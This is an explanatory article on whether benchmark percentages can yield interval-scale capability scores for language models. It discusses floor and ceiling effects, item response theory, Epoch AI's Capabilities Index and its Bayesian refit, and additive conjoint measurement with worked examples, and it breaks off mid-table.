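# Interval-scale capability scores for language models

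## What an interval scale is and why benchmark percentages do not give one

An interval-scale capability score is a single number that measures how capable a language model is, on a scale where equal gaps between numbers represent equal differences in capability. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers want such a score to measure how fast these systems improve, whether the improvement is speeding up, and how much capability a given amount of extra computing power adds. These scores are based mostly on test results, most of which are percentages.

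A benchmark combines a set of test data with a rule for scoring. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adopts a definition in which users also take the benchmark to represent some wider task or capability. For example, a model that solves 60 of 100 mathematics problems scores 60%, and people read that score as a sign of general mathematical ability. The score shows what share of the problems the model solved, but it is doubtful as a measure of how much mathematical ability the model has.

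### Floors, ceilings and the mix of questions

Suppose one model raises its score from 10% to 20% and another goes from 80% to 90%. Each now solves ten more questions in every hundred, but whether they improved equally in capability depends on the test.

Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options earns about 25%, as Ho, Denain and colleagues note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Scores of 10% and 20% are both below chance, so the difference between them is not evidence of new knowledge. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a flawless model scores about 90%, so the step from 80% to 90% covers all the improvement measurable above 80%.

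When models all score near 0% or all near 100% on a benchmark, their scores don't show how much they differ in capability. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, call these floor and ceiling effects. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2, OpenAI's models from 2018 and 2019, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading.

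Ceiling effects are now common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models score close to the highest level yet observed and differ by no more than statistical error. It found signs of saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. Several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and developers have begun to leave it out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models with no reported MMLU score, though it notes that a developer may omit a benchmark for other reasons.

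*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment showing that models with the same perfect score can differ in capability. The researchers selected questions that the three strongest models of one half-year had all solved. They then showed a judge, itself a language model, only correct solutions to such questions from 16 newer models, so every newer model had a perfect record on the evidence the judge saw. The judge compared solutions in pairs to predict how capable the models would be on harder questions. Its squared error was about a fifth of the squared error from assigning each newer model the average capability of the older ones.

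The middle of the range has its own problem, which comes from the mix of questions. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write a benchmark score as an average over difficulties:

S = (1/n) Σ s(zᵢ)

Here n is the number of questions, zᵢ is the difficulty of question i, and s(z) is the model's expected success on questions of difficulty z. The score therefore depends both on the model, through s, and on the difficulties the benchmark's makers happened to include.

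In an invented example, three successive models solve 60%, 80% and 90% of easy questions, and 5%, 15% and 45% of hard ones. On a benchmark with nine easy questions for every hard one, they score 54.5%, 73.5% and 85.5%, so progress seems to be slowing, with gains of 19 and then 12 points. On a benchmark with nine hard questions for every easy one, the same models score 10.5%, 21.5% and 49.5%, so progress seems to be speeding up, with gains of 11 and then 28 points.

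Real benchmarks are uneven in this way. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 popular benchmarks and found that 8 had a gap, a stretch with no questions, covering at least a tenth of the difficulty range. In AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the widest gap covered 18% of the range. Sun and colleagues also proved that any number of repeated runs can fail to reveal an improvement confined to a stretch no wider than the largest gap. The widths need some caution because they come from a fitted difficulty scale and are meaningful only if distances along that scale are.

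### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" means. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in what can be done to the numbers while leaving the scale intact. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies his scheme to AI.

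| Scale | Changes that leave it intact | Familiar example | Perrier's AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius | A "hypothetical" capability score from a statistical model |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | Length | Training time, energy use |

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. On an interval scale, the differences between them are also meaningful, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. A ratio scale has a true zero, so it makes sense to say "twice as much". Stevens offered a quick test: if the numbers are just as useful after being squared or cubed, the scale is not an interval scale.

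Converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius changes their ratios but preserves the ratios of their differences. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, compare a day at 100 degrees Fahrenheit with one at 110. The ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the same two days are 37.8 and 43.3 degrees, and the ratio is 1.15. "Ten per cent hotter" is therefore true only in Fahrenheit, and no weather experiment could show which scale is right. If three days reach 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, however, the first rise is 0.95 times the second on both scales.

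Suppes and Zinnes drew a general rule from such cases: a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every transformation that the scale allows. They conceded in a footnote that this condition may be necessary but not sufficient. Under the rule, one asks whether all the acceptable ways of assigning the numbers agree up to a choice of zero and unit, which is a more tractable question than whether two intervals are "really" equal. For capability scores, most of the argument is over which assignments are acceptable.

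When data are ordinal, which of two averages is higher can depend on the numbers assigned to the categories. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, gives the example of an air-quality scale that runs from 1 for unhealthy to 5 for excellent, and notes that 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23 would do just as well. If one city has an unhealthy day and an excellent day, and another has an acceptable day and a good day, the second city has the higher average on the first numbering (3.5 against 3) but the lower average on the other (11.5 against 12). *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that leaderboards routinely treat ordinal ratings of model answers as if they had equal intervals, an error that more data cannot fix. Stevens, however, thought averages of ordinal data often led to fruitful results and saw little good in outlawing them, so long as people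 drew their conclusions cautiously.

### The same history, steady or explosive

If a model's capability score is 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, progress looks steady. Taking the exponential of each score gives 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The yearly gains are then 4.7 and 12.7, so the pace of progress seems to have nearly tripled. Taking logarithms of the original scores gives 0, 0.7 and 1.1, which looks like a slowdown. All three sets of scores put the years in the same order, so if the evidence supports only that order, it can't show whether progress was steady, speeding up or slowing down.

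AI research has a real pair of scales related in this way. Ho and colleagues fitted a capability score C to results from 38 benchmarks and compared it with the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The two were related roughly by

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit was fairly close, with an R² of 0.85. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units of C a year, which is a straight line on the capability score. The same gain multiplies time horizons by about 7.6 each year, and by about 58 over two years, so this steady progress looks explosive when plotted as time horizons.

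### Which questions need intervals

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "AI is hitting the wall" need an interval scale on the vertical axis, and that no existing measure of AI capability supplies one. Whether or not he is right about the measures, the questions that depend on intervals are easy to pick out, because each compares one difference with another:

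- **Rate of progress.** Did models gain more this year than last year?
- **Acceleration.** Are the gains in equal periods getting larger?
- **Returns to compute.** Does each tenfold increase in computing power buy as much capability as the one before? Compute has a true zero and an agreed unit, so the uncertainty is all on the capability side.
- **Size of a lead.** Is the best model further ahead of the second than the second is of the third?

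Knowing only the order of scores is not enough to tell whether progress is accelerating. For scores x₁, x₂ and x₃ at equal intervals of time, acceleration means that x₃ − x₂ exceeds x₂ − x₁. Changing the zero and the unit multiplies both differences by the same positive number, so the comparison still holds. Taking logarithms preserves the order of the scores but can reverse the comparison. Scores of 1, 2 and 3.5 show growing gains, but their logarithms, 0, 0.69 and 1.25, show shrinking ones. Strictly, a claim of acceleration requires slightly less than an interval scale. Suppes and Zinnes describe "hyperordinal" scales, which preserve the order of differences without fixing their relative size. On such a scale, one could say that progress had sped up but not by what factor. Saying "twice as capable" requires a true zero, which none of these scales has.

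Other questions depend only on the order of the scores, such as which of two models is better at a given kind of task, whether a new release has beaten the record, or whether a model has passed the level at which its developer promised extra safeguards. The answers stay the same however the scale is stretched, but they assume that there is a single order. If one model does better on easy questions and another on hard ones, the benchmark's mix of questions can determine which model scores higher.

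### From percentages to a capability score

Most attempts to get intervals out of percentages start from a single equation. It belongs to item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses it to compute the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research organisation's single score fitted from many benchmarks:

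score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope α, which psychometricians call "discrimination", sets how fast the expected score rises with capability. The response curve σ, which statisticians call the link function, converts any number into an expected score between 0 and 1. Here σ is the S-shaped logistic curve.

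Epoch AI gives the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, and multiplying by the slope gives 0.966. The model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)), or 72%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, the same model's expected score is 59%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

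We can also use the equation to calculate capability from scores. With a slope of 1, going from 10% to 20% takes 0.81 units of capability, and so does going from 80% to 90%. Going from 50% to 60% takes only 0.41, while going from 90% to 99% takes 2.40. The first two gains are equal because the logistic curve is symmetric, and only if the benchmark has no guessing floor and no faulty answers. A lopsided curve would make them unequal.

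As long as the curve stays fixed, C is on an interval scale, where only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Expected scores stay the same if we add a constant to every C and D, or if we divide every C and D by a positive number and multiply the slopes by that number, but cubing every C and D changes them. On this basis, Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

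Researchers disagree about what makes a capability score an interval scale. Some fit a latent-trait model, such as the equation above, to many benchmark results and treat its units as equal steps of capability. A stricter group first requires evidence that capability and difficulty combine additively, and favours the Rasch model, the version of the equation in which every item has the same slope. Others fix the difficulty of tasks in advance, either by how long humans need to complete them or by rating their demands, and measure a language model's capability by the difficulty level it reaches. Still others hold that benchmark results can be used to rank language models but not to measure the distances between them.

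## Fitting one latent capability to many benchmarks

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 means using results from different tests, and few models have scores on the same ones. In the latent-trait view, a single hidden, or "latent", capability underlies all of a model's scores, so the logistic equation can still link these results.

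The case for fitting one capability score to many benchmarks is largely practical. Ho and colleagues ran no new tests and collected none of the human votes that some leaderboards use to rank chatbots. Their equation used no information about release dates, training compute or task length, yet the scores of record-setting models rose roughly linearly over time. No single benchmark could have shown this trend, because none can distinguish between models at both the weak and strong ends of the range. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe capability, but they wanted to see whether the simplest version of the approach would give informative results.

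The response curve was also chosen for its simplicity. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, which rules out the simplest option, a straight line. In its summary of the method, Epoch AI describes the result as an S-curve, where scores rise in proportion to capability in the middle and level off at the floor and the ceiling.

### How shared models link two tests

The scores below come from an early release of the ECI, for which Epoch AI published the underlying data. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME contains much harder competition problems.

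| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | ECI in that release |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 54% | – | 111.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 3% | 115.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82% | 4% | 122.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 126.1 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | – | 87% | 150.0 |

LLaMA-65B and GPT-5 have no test in common here. To compare them, it helps to rewrite the equation in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the expected score s divided by the shortfall from 100%:

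ln(s / (1 − s)) = α(C − D)

When two models take the same benchmark, its difficulty D cancels out, and the difference in their log-odds is the slope times the difference in their capabilities. GPT-4o mini took both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, so it can link LLaMA-65B's result on the first to GPT-5's result on the second. On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini's log-odds are 2.31 and LLaMA-65B's are 0.16, a gap of 2.15. On OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-5's log-odds are 1.90 and GPT-4o mini's are −2.59, a gap of 4.49. If both benchmarks had a slope of 1, GPT-5 would be 6.64 units above LLaMA-65B.

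The slopes must also be estimated from the data, which requires at least two models scored on both benchmarks. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash are 0.80 apart in log-odds on GSM8K and 0.59 apart on OTIS Mock AIME. Setting GSM8K's slope to 1 gives OTIS Mock AIME a slope of 0.74 and GPT-5 a lead of about 6 units over GPT-4o mini. If Llama 3.1-8B replaces Gemini 1.5 Flash, the OTIS Mock AIME slope is 1.12 and the lead is about 4 units.

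The whole difference comes from a single percentage point on the harder test, 3% against 4%. It doesn't change the order of the models, but it changes the size of the gap by half. A full fit reduces this problem by using all the shared models and benchmarks at once. For example, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash have nearly the same scores in the table but are more than six ECI points apart, because their results on other benchmarks differ. However, the link between an easy test and a hard one often depends on models that score very high on the easy test and very low on the hard one, and near 0% and 100%, small errors in the scores become large errors in log-odds.

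### The 2025 data and fit

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. Some came from Epoch AI's own evaluations, which use a consistent set-up, and the rest came from outside sources whose set-ups varied. The researchers dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to link the benchmarks together. Their main analysis used models from 2023 onwards because earlier results were sparse.

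They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares, which finds the values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. To this sum they added an L2 penalty, which grows with the squares of the fitted values and keeps them from becoming extreme. Without a penalty like this, a model with only perfect scores would have no finite best estimate, because raising its capability would always bring its predicted scores closer to 100%. They fixed one benchmark's difficulty and slope to set the zero and the unit, which left 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each. The computation takes a few seconds.

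On the resulting scale, Claude 2.0 has a capability of 1.40, GPT-4 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 at high effort 2.65. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing differences in capability to familiar gaps. For example, o1-mini is better than GPT-4 by half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump".

When Ho and colleagues added the earlier data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came to about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to about 1.0. Many users had felt that the earlier step was bigger. A ranking gives only the order of the models, so comparing the sizes of the steps requires an interval scale. Ho and colleagues offered two explanations for the mismatch. Many more notable models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which may have made the overall change less striking, and the estimates for the oldest models are especially unreliable. They did not settle which of these was responsible.

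The fit held up when they changed the data. They removed random sets of benchmarks 100 times, and the median rate of progress among leading models was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks that none of them do, to see whether developers had trained for the tests they report. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about a fifth of a year's progress, but random splits of the benchmarks produced differences as large. This comparison averages over all models, so it could miss a problem confined to some of them. On its current page for the index, Epoch AI reports some evidence that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are tuned more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make their gap to closed models look smaller than it is.

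### How well one number predicts the scores

Ho and colleagues compared the equation's predictions with the real scores using R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Some of this agreement is expected because the equation was fitted to the same scores. They also ran a ten-fold cross-validation, which predicts each tenth of the data from the rest. Alongside it, they reported a mean squared error of 0.0098 for the logistic curve, so a typical prediction missed by about ten percentage points.

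This is good evidence that the benchmarks have a lot in common. The capability score also tracked time horizons more closely than the typical single benchmark did. But a ten-point error is larger than many of the differences between rival models on any one benchmark.

Specialised models account for at least part of the largest prediction errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the predictions were too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

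The difficulty of a new benchmark is also hard to estimate when nearly every model scores close to zero. The results then all lie on the flat lower end of the S-curve, where a hard benchmark and an extremely hard one produce similar scores. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

### The current index

The ECI has changed since the 2025 paper. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and describes several adjustments to the scores before the fit. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. Where it knows how many of a benchmark's questions are faulty, it also rescales scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. For each model, it keeps the best score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort.

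Some of these adjustments are large. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 at 43%, so the highest achievable score was 57%. Dividing by that maximum raises a score of 25% to 44% and a score of 10% to 18%. The gap between two models with those scores grows from 1.10 to 1.30 in log-odds, so correcting for faulty questions changes the distances between models as well as their scores.

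In November 2026 Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian method for fitting the equation. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say Epoch AI switched because the new method has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For the earlier index, Epoch AI estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping. It drew new samples from the observed scores, refitted the equation to each sample and measured how much the results varied. The Bayesian fit gives a joint probability distribution over all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. To compare two models, one can take many draws from that distribution and count how often each model has the higher capability.

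The equation for the expected score μ is the same as before. What is new is an explicit account of how real scores scatter around it. Epoch AI assumes that they follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, with

standard deviation = 2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ_b is the noise of benchmark b, defined as the standard deviation when the expected score is 50%. If σ_b is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2.8 points at 98%. The new fit therefore penalizes a five-point miss lightly at 50% and heavily at 98%, whereas the 2025 least-squares fit penalized it equally anywhere on the curve. Each benchmark has its own σ_b, so an erratic benchmark has less influence on the result than a consistent one.

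A beta distribution cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that this choice affects the index. Under the formula above, if a model gets everything right on a benchmark with a σ_b of 10 points, recording the result as 99.99% instead of 99.9% makes it about 83 times stronger as evidence that the model's expected score was 98% rather than 90%.

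A Bayesian fit also needs priors, which are distributions describing what values are plausible before seeing the data. Capability and difficulty have flat priors, which treat all values within a wide range as equally likely. For the slopes and noise levels, Epoch AI uses hierarchical priors. The fit estimates how much benchmarks typically differ and pulls each benchmark's estimate towards the typical value, most strongly for benchmarks with few results. The prior for how much slopes vary is centred on a spread that puts about two-thirds of them within a factor of 1.65 of the typical slope. As in 2025, separate constraints set the zero and the unit of the scale.

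Epoch AI reports that the estimates of capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated. A steep slope with small gaps between models can fit a set of scores almost as well as a shallow slope with large gaps, as in the OTIS Mock AIME example. The priors therefore somewhat affect the estimated gaps wherever benchmarks share few models.

A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling to be included. The older rule required four scores of any size. If a model qualifies, all its scores count. Scores near 0% or 100% mostly bound capability from one side, so a model with only such scores could be almost anywhere beyond that bound. In early December 2026, Epoch AI's list of included benchmarks still described the older rule.

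The published ECI is the mean of a model's distribution, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the equation and the priors are right, the model's capability has a 90% chance of lying in that interval. The interval does not account for the possibility that a single number is the wrong way to describe a model's capability.

Gaps between scores can also change when the data change. In the early release of the index, Epoch AI gave o1-mini, o1 and o3 at high effort scores of 136.8, 140.7 and 144.3, with nearly equal steps of 3.8 and 3.6 points. In figures it published in September 2026, shortly before the Bayesian switch, the scores were 136.6, 142.7 and 147.1, with steps of 6.0 and 4.4 points. Combining effort settings and adding new benchmarks may each explain some of the change. A different zero or unit can't explain it, because neither would alter the ratio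 between the two gaps. The September list gave o1-mini a 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0, which is wide enough to cover much of the difference. For now, it seems safer to compare large gaps on the ECI than small ones.

### What Epoch AI means by a linear scale

Epoch AI writes on the index's page that the "ECI scale is linear." In the equation, this means that a given gain in ECI adds the same amount to a model's log-odds of success on a benchmark, and so multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the model's starting score. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds by e^2.1, or about 8.2, whether a model goes from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, the factor is about 2.2.

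By the same arithmetic, raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The odds rise sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1, which is an increase of 2.77 in log-odds. Dividing 2.77 by each benchmark's slope gives the two figures.

A benchmark with a steep slope separates models well over a short range. Near ARC-AGI's difficulty of 145.4, each ECI point raises the expected score by about five percentage points on ARC-AGI and two on WeirdML. WeirdML is better at separating models with much higher ECIs. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. At that level, the equation gives an expected score of 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML. Ten more ECI points would add about 0.2 percentage points on ARC-AGI and about five on WeirdML.

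Treating the scale as linear can reverse a judgement made from percentages. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so Claude Fable 5.2 is further above GPT-5 (24 points) than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 points). In expected benchmark scores, the earlier gap is the larger one. GPT-5 is 69 percentage points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ARC-AGI and 37 above it on WeirdML, while Claude Fable 5.2 is 27 and 32 above GPT-5. A supporter of the latent-trait view would say the percentages are misleading because the benchmarks are running out of hard questions.

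Epoch AI limits the claim in two ways. First, other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. When the index launched, for example, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Second, the slope of a trend in ECI points per year has no meaning by itself, although a change in that slope indicates faster or slower progress. Both limits are consistent with an interval scale. But the steps are equal because the logistic curve treats equal factors in the odds as equal amounts of capability. This is an assumption, and the fit would have produced a "linear" scale whatever the scores had been. The data determine where models and benchmarks sit on the scale and how closely the curve matches the results.

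### Whole benchmarks or single questions

Item response theory was designed for individual questions that a test-taker gets right or wrong. The ECI applies the theory's equation to whole benchmarks, treating each as one question with partial credit. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) instead used the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks to estimate a difficulty and a slope for every question.

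They used those estimates to choose questions suited to the model under test. After each answer, they updated the model's estimated ability and picked the question with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. Fisher information is a²p(1 − p) for a question with slope a and probability of success p. For a given slope, it is highest when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability, so the next question is harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

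They tested this on versions of six models saved at different points in training. One measure was how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests similar abilities. With ten randomly chosen questions, predictions from ranks based on the percentage correct were off by 20.0 places on average. Using an ability estimate instead cut this to 14.1, and also choosing the questions adaptively cut it to 10.1. With 500 questions, the three figures were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so most of the advantage is in short tests. Question-level estimates can therefore improve rankings, but these results don't show that equal differences in estimated ability represent equal differences in capability, because stretching parts of the scale would leave the ranks unchanged.

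Hofmann and colleagues also tried fitting a single ability to all six benchmarks, as the ECI does, and got worse results than with a separate ability for each. This is some evidence against one general capability, but they compared fairly similar models at closely spaced stages of training. Across the ECI's much wider range of models, differences in overall strength may outweigh differences between skills.

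Treating a benchmark as one item hides its faulty questions. When questions are fitted separately, a question that strong models fail about as often as weak ones gets a low estimated slope, so an adaptive test will rarely use it. Using a list of known errors in MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues found that a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. Epoch AI fits whole benchmarks, so it can correct for faulty questions only if someone has already counted them.

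How much each benchmark counts is also partly arbitrary. An MMLU score summarises about 16,000 questions, but the 2025 fit gives it the same weight as a score from a much smaller test. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any questions. The separate noise levels in the Bayesian index help with differences in reliability but do not correct this arbitrary weighting. Some scores are also not percentages of correct answers. One writing benchmark uses an average rating, and a set of games uses average progress, so an expected score of 50% means something different on each.

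Fitting a benchmark's overall score discards the spread of difficulty among its questions, which is the most serious loss for an interval scale. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of −4 and half have a difficulty of 4, all with a slope of 1. A model whose capability improves from −6 to −2 raises its score from 6% to 44%, because it learns to solve most of the easy half. Improving by another four units, from −2 to 2, raises its score only to 56%, because no questions have difficulties between −4 and 4. A single logistic curve for the whole benchmark would make the first capability gain appear more than five times as large as the second. Fitting each question separately could show that the gains are equal, provided that the logistic curve was right for each question. In the ECI, other benchmarks with questions in the gap can partly correct the error, but they are not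 guaranteed to do so.

Question-level data have limits too. Hofmann and colleagues could not tell how hard a question was if none of the 102 models had solved it, so all such questions share the same maximum difficulty until stronger models take the test. Many benchmarks also have no published question-level results. Ho and colleagues therefore used whole-benchmark scores, which let them cover a much wider range of difficulty and a longer period. They consider a question-level version across many good benchmarks a promising next step.

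## Requiring additive structure before claiming equal intervals

The ECI's equal steps come from an assumed curve. A stricter school of measurement thinks no one should claim equal intervals until the results have passed tests that they could have failed and that use only the order of the results. These tests come from additive conjoint measurement, a theory of when the order of outcomes shows that the two factors behind them have values that add.

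### Equal steps from order alone

Weight is easy to measure because one can put two lumps of clay together and weigh the result. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979) use this example in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* to explain that psychologists long seemed limited to ordinal scales because nobody could combine two abilities in the same way. In 1940, most members of the British Association's committee decided that fundamental measurement was impossible in psychology because the field had no such way of combining things, as Narens and Luce (1986) recount in *Measurement*.

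In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved that measurement can do without one. Their theory needs only two factors that jointly produce an outcome, and an order among the outcomes. For language models, the factors are the model and the test, and the outcome is the success rate. The question is whether there is some increasing function f for which

f(success rate) = capability + easiness

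Easiness is difficulty with its sign reversed. The theory leaves f open, so it doesn't assume a logistic curve or any other shape.

The order of scores can produce equal steps between models. If model m₀ scores 30% on a test y and model m₁ scores 30% on a harder test x, the improvement from m₀ to m₁ exactly offsets the switch from y to x. If m₁ scores 45% on y and a third model, m₂, scores 45% on x, the improvement from m₁ to m₂ offsets the same switch, so the two improvements are equal. Repeating this gives a series of equally spaced models, which measurement theorists call a standard sequence. It depends only on which scores match, not on the number of percentage points between scores. Narens and Luce note that researchers built such sequences for loudness in the 1970s.

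The ladder gives an interval scale only under certain conditions. Independence requires that if one model beats another on one test, it beats it on every test, and that if one test is easier than another for one model, it is easier for all of them. Double cancellation, worked through below, ensures that ladders built with different pairs of tests agree. Solvability requires the matching models to exist. Its weaker, "restricted" form requires only that if one model scores above 45% on a test and another scores below 45%, some possible model scores exactly 45%. The Archimedean condition rules out infinite gaps, so enough equal steps eventually pass any model.

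If all of these hold, there are capabilities C and easiness values E whose sums put every success rate in the right order. Any other values that do so have the form

C′ = kC + l and E′ = kE + m, with k > 0

This is an interval scale. Models and tests share the unit k, so one can compare a gap between two models with a gap between two tests.

A finite table of results can refute independence or double cancellation but not the other two conditions, which concern models that may not exist. Solvability is an idealisation for language models because companies release only a limited number, although versions saved during training could fill many of the gaps.

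### A table that no additive scale fits

These invented success rates are for three models, a, b and c, on three tests that get easier from x to z.

| Model | Test x | Test y | Test z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | .10 | .30 | .40 |
| b | .25 | .45 | .70 |
| c | .50 | .65 | .90 |

The scores rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds, and the table looks like good evidence for a single scale. But model a on test y beats model b on test x (.30 against .25), and b on z beats c on y (.70 against .65). If capability and easiness add, then

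a + y > b + x

b + z > c + y

Adding the two lines and cancelling b and y leaves a + z > c + x. Model a should therefore score higher on z than model c does on x, but a scores .40 and c scores .50. No increasing response curve can remove this contradiction, because the argument uses only the order of the scores, which every such curve preserves.

The same failure can be described in terms of gaps. Switching from x to y is worth more than the improvement from a to b, and switching from y to z is worth more than the improvement from b to c. Switching from x to z should then be worth more than the improvement from a to c, but it is worth less.

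Raising model a's score on z from .40 to .55 removes the contradiction. Capabilities of 0, 2 and 6 and easiness values of 0, 3 and 8 then give sums in the right order. The corrected table also shows that the gap between b and c is larger than the gap between a and b. Model c scores higher on x than b does on y, so the gap between b and c is larger than the difference in easiness between x and y, which is larger than the gap between a and b. But the table doesn't show how much larger the second gap is, because capabilities of 0, 2 and 20 with easiness values of 0, 3 and 22 fit just as well. Nine scores can put two gaps in order, as on a hyperordinal scale, but determining their relative size takes a long series of models and tests.

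Perline and colleagues explain that when a table is already in order, double cancellation can fail only in comparisons between a weaker model on an easier test and a stronger model on a harder one. They also warn that a large table can pass every three-by-three check and still not be additive, because longer chains of comparisons can contradict one another. Double cancellation is enough only in combination with the other conditions. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that double cancellation does not follow from a consistent order, restricted solvability, the Archimedean condition and a further rule about consistent trade-offs, so it has to be checked against data.

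### Parallel curves in the Rasch model

The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, has additive structure built in. For a single item, such as one exam question, with success probability p,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = C − D

This is the ECI's equation with every slope set to 1. The difficulty D again cancels out when two models take the same item, and with no slope to multiply the difference, their log-odds differ by C₁ − C₂ on every item. If that gap is 1, the stronger model's odds of solving any item are 2.72 times the weaker model's. When the weaker model solves an item 50% of the time, the stronger one solves it 73% of the time. On a harder item, the figures might be 12% and 27%.

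Rasch called this property "specific objectivity", meaning that a comparison of two test-takers does not depend on which items they took, and a comparison of two items does not depend on who took them. He also pointed out that one can check the model's adequacy independently of both the abilities and the difficulties.

Under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information about a test-taker's ability, so which questions they got right doesn't matter. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the converse, that if a benchmark's total score is all one needs to know about a model, and each answer is either right or wrong, the answers must follow the Rasch model. People who treat percentages correct as complete measures of ability are therefore implicitly assuming the Rasch model.

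Unequal slopes break the invariance. For example, two items can both have a difficulty of 0 but have slopes of 0.5 and 2.

| Model's capability | Success on the shallow item | Success on the steep item |
|---|---|---|
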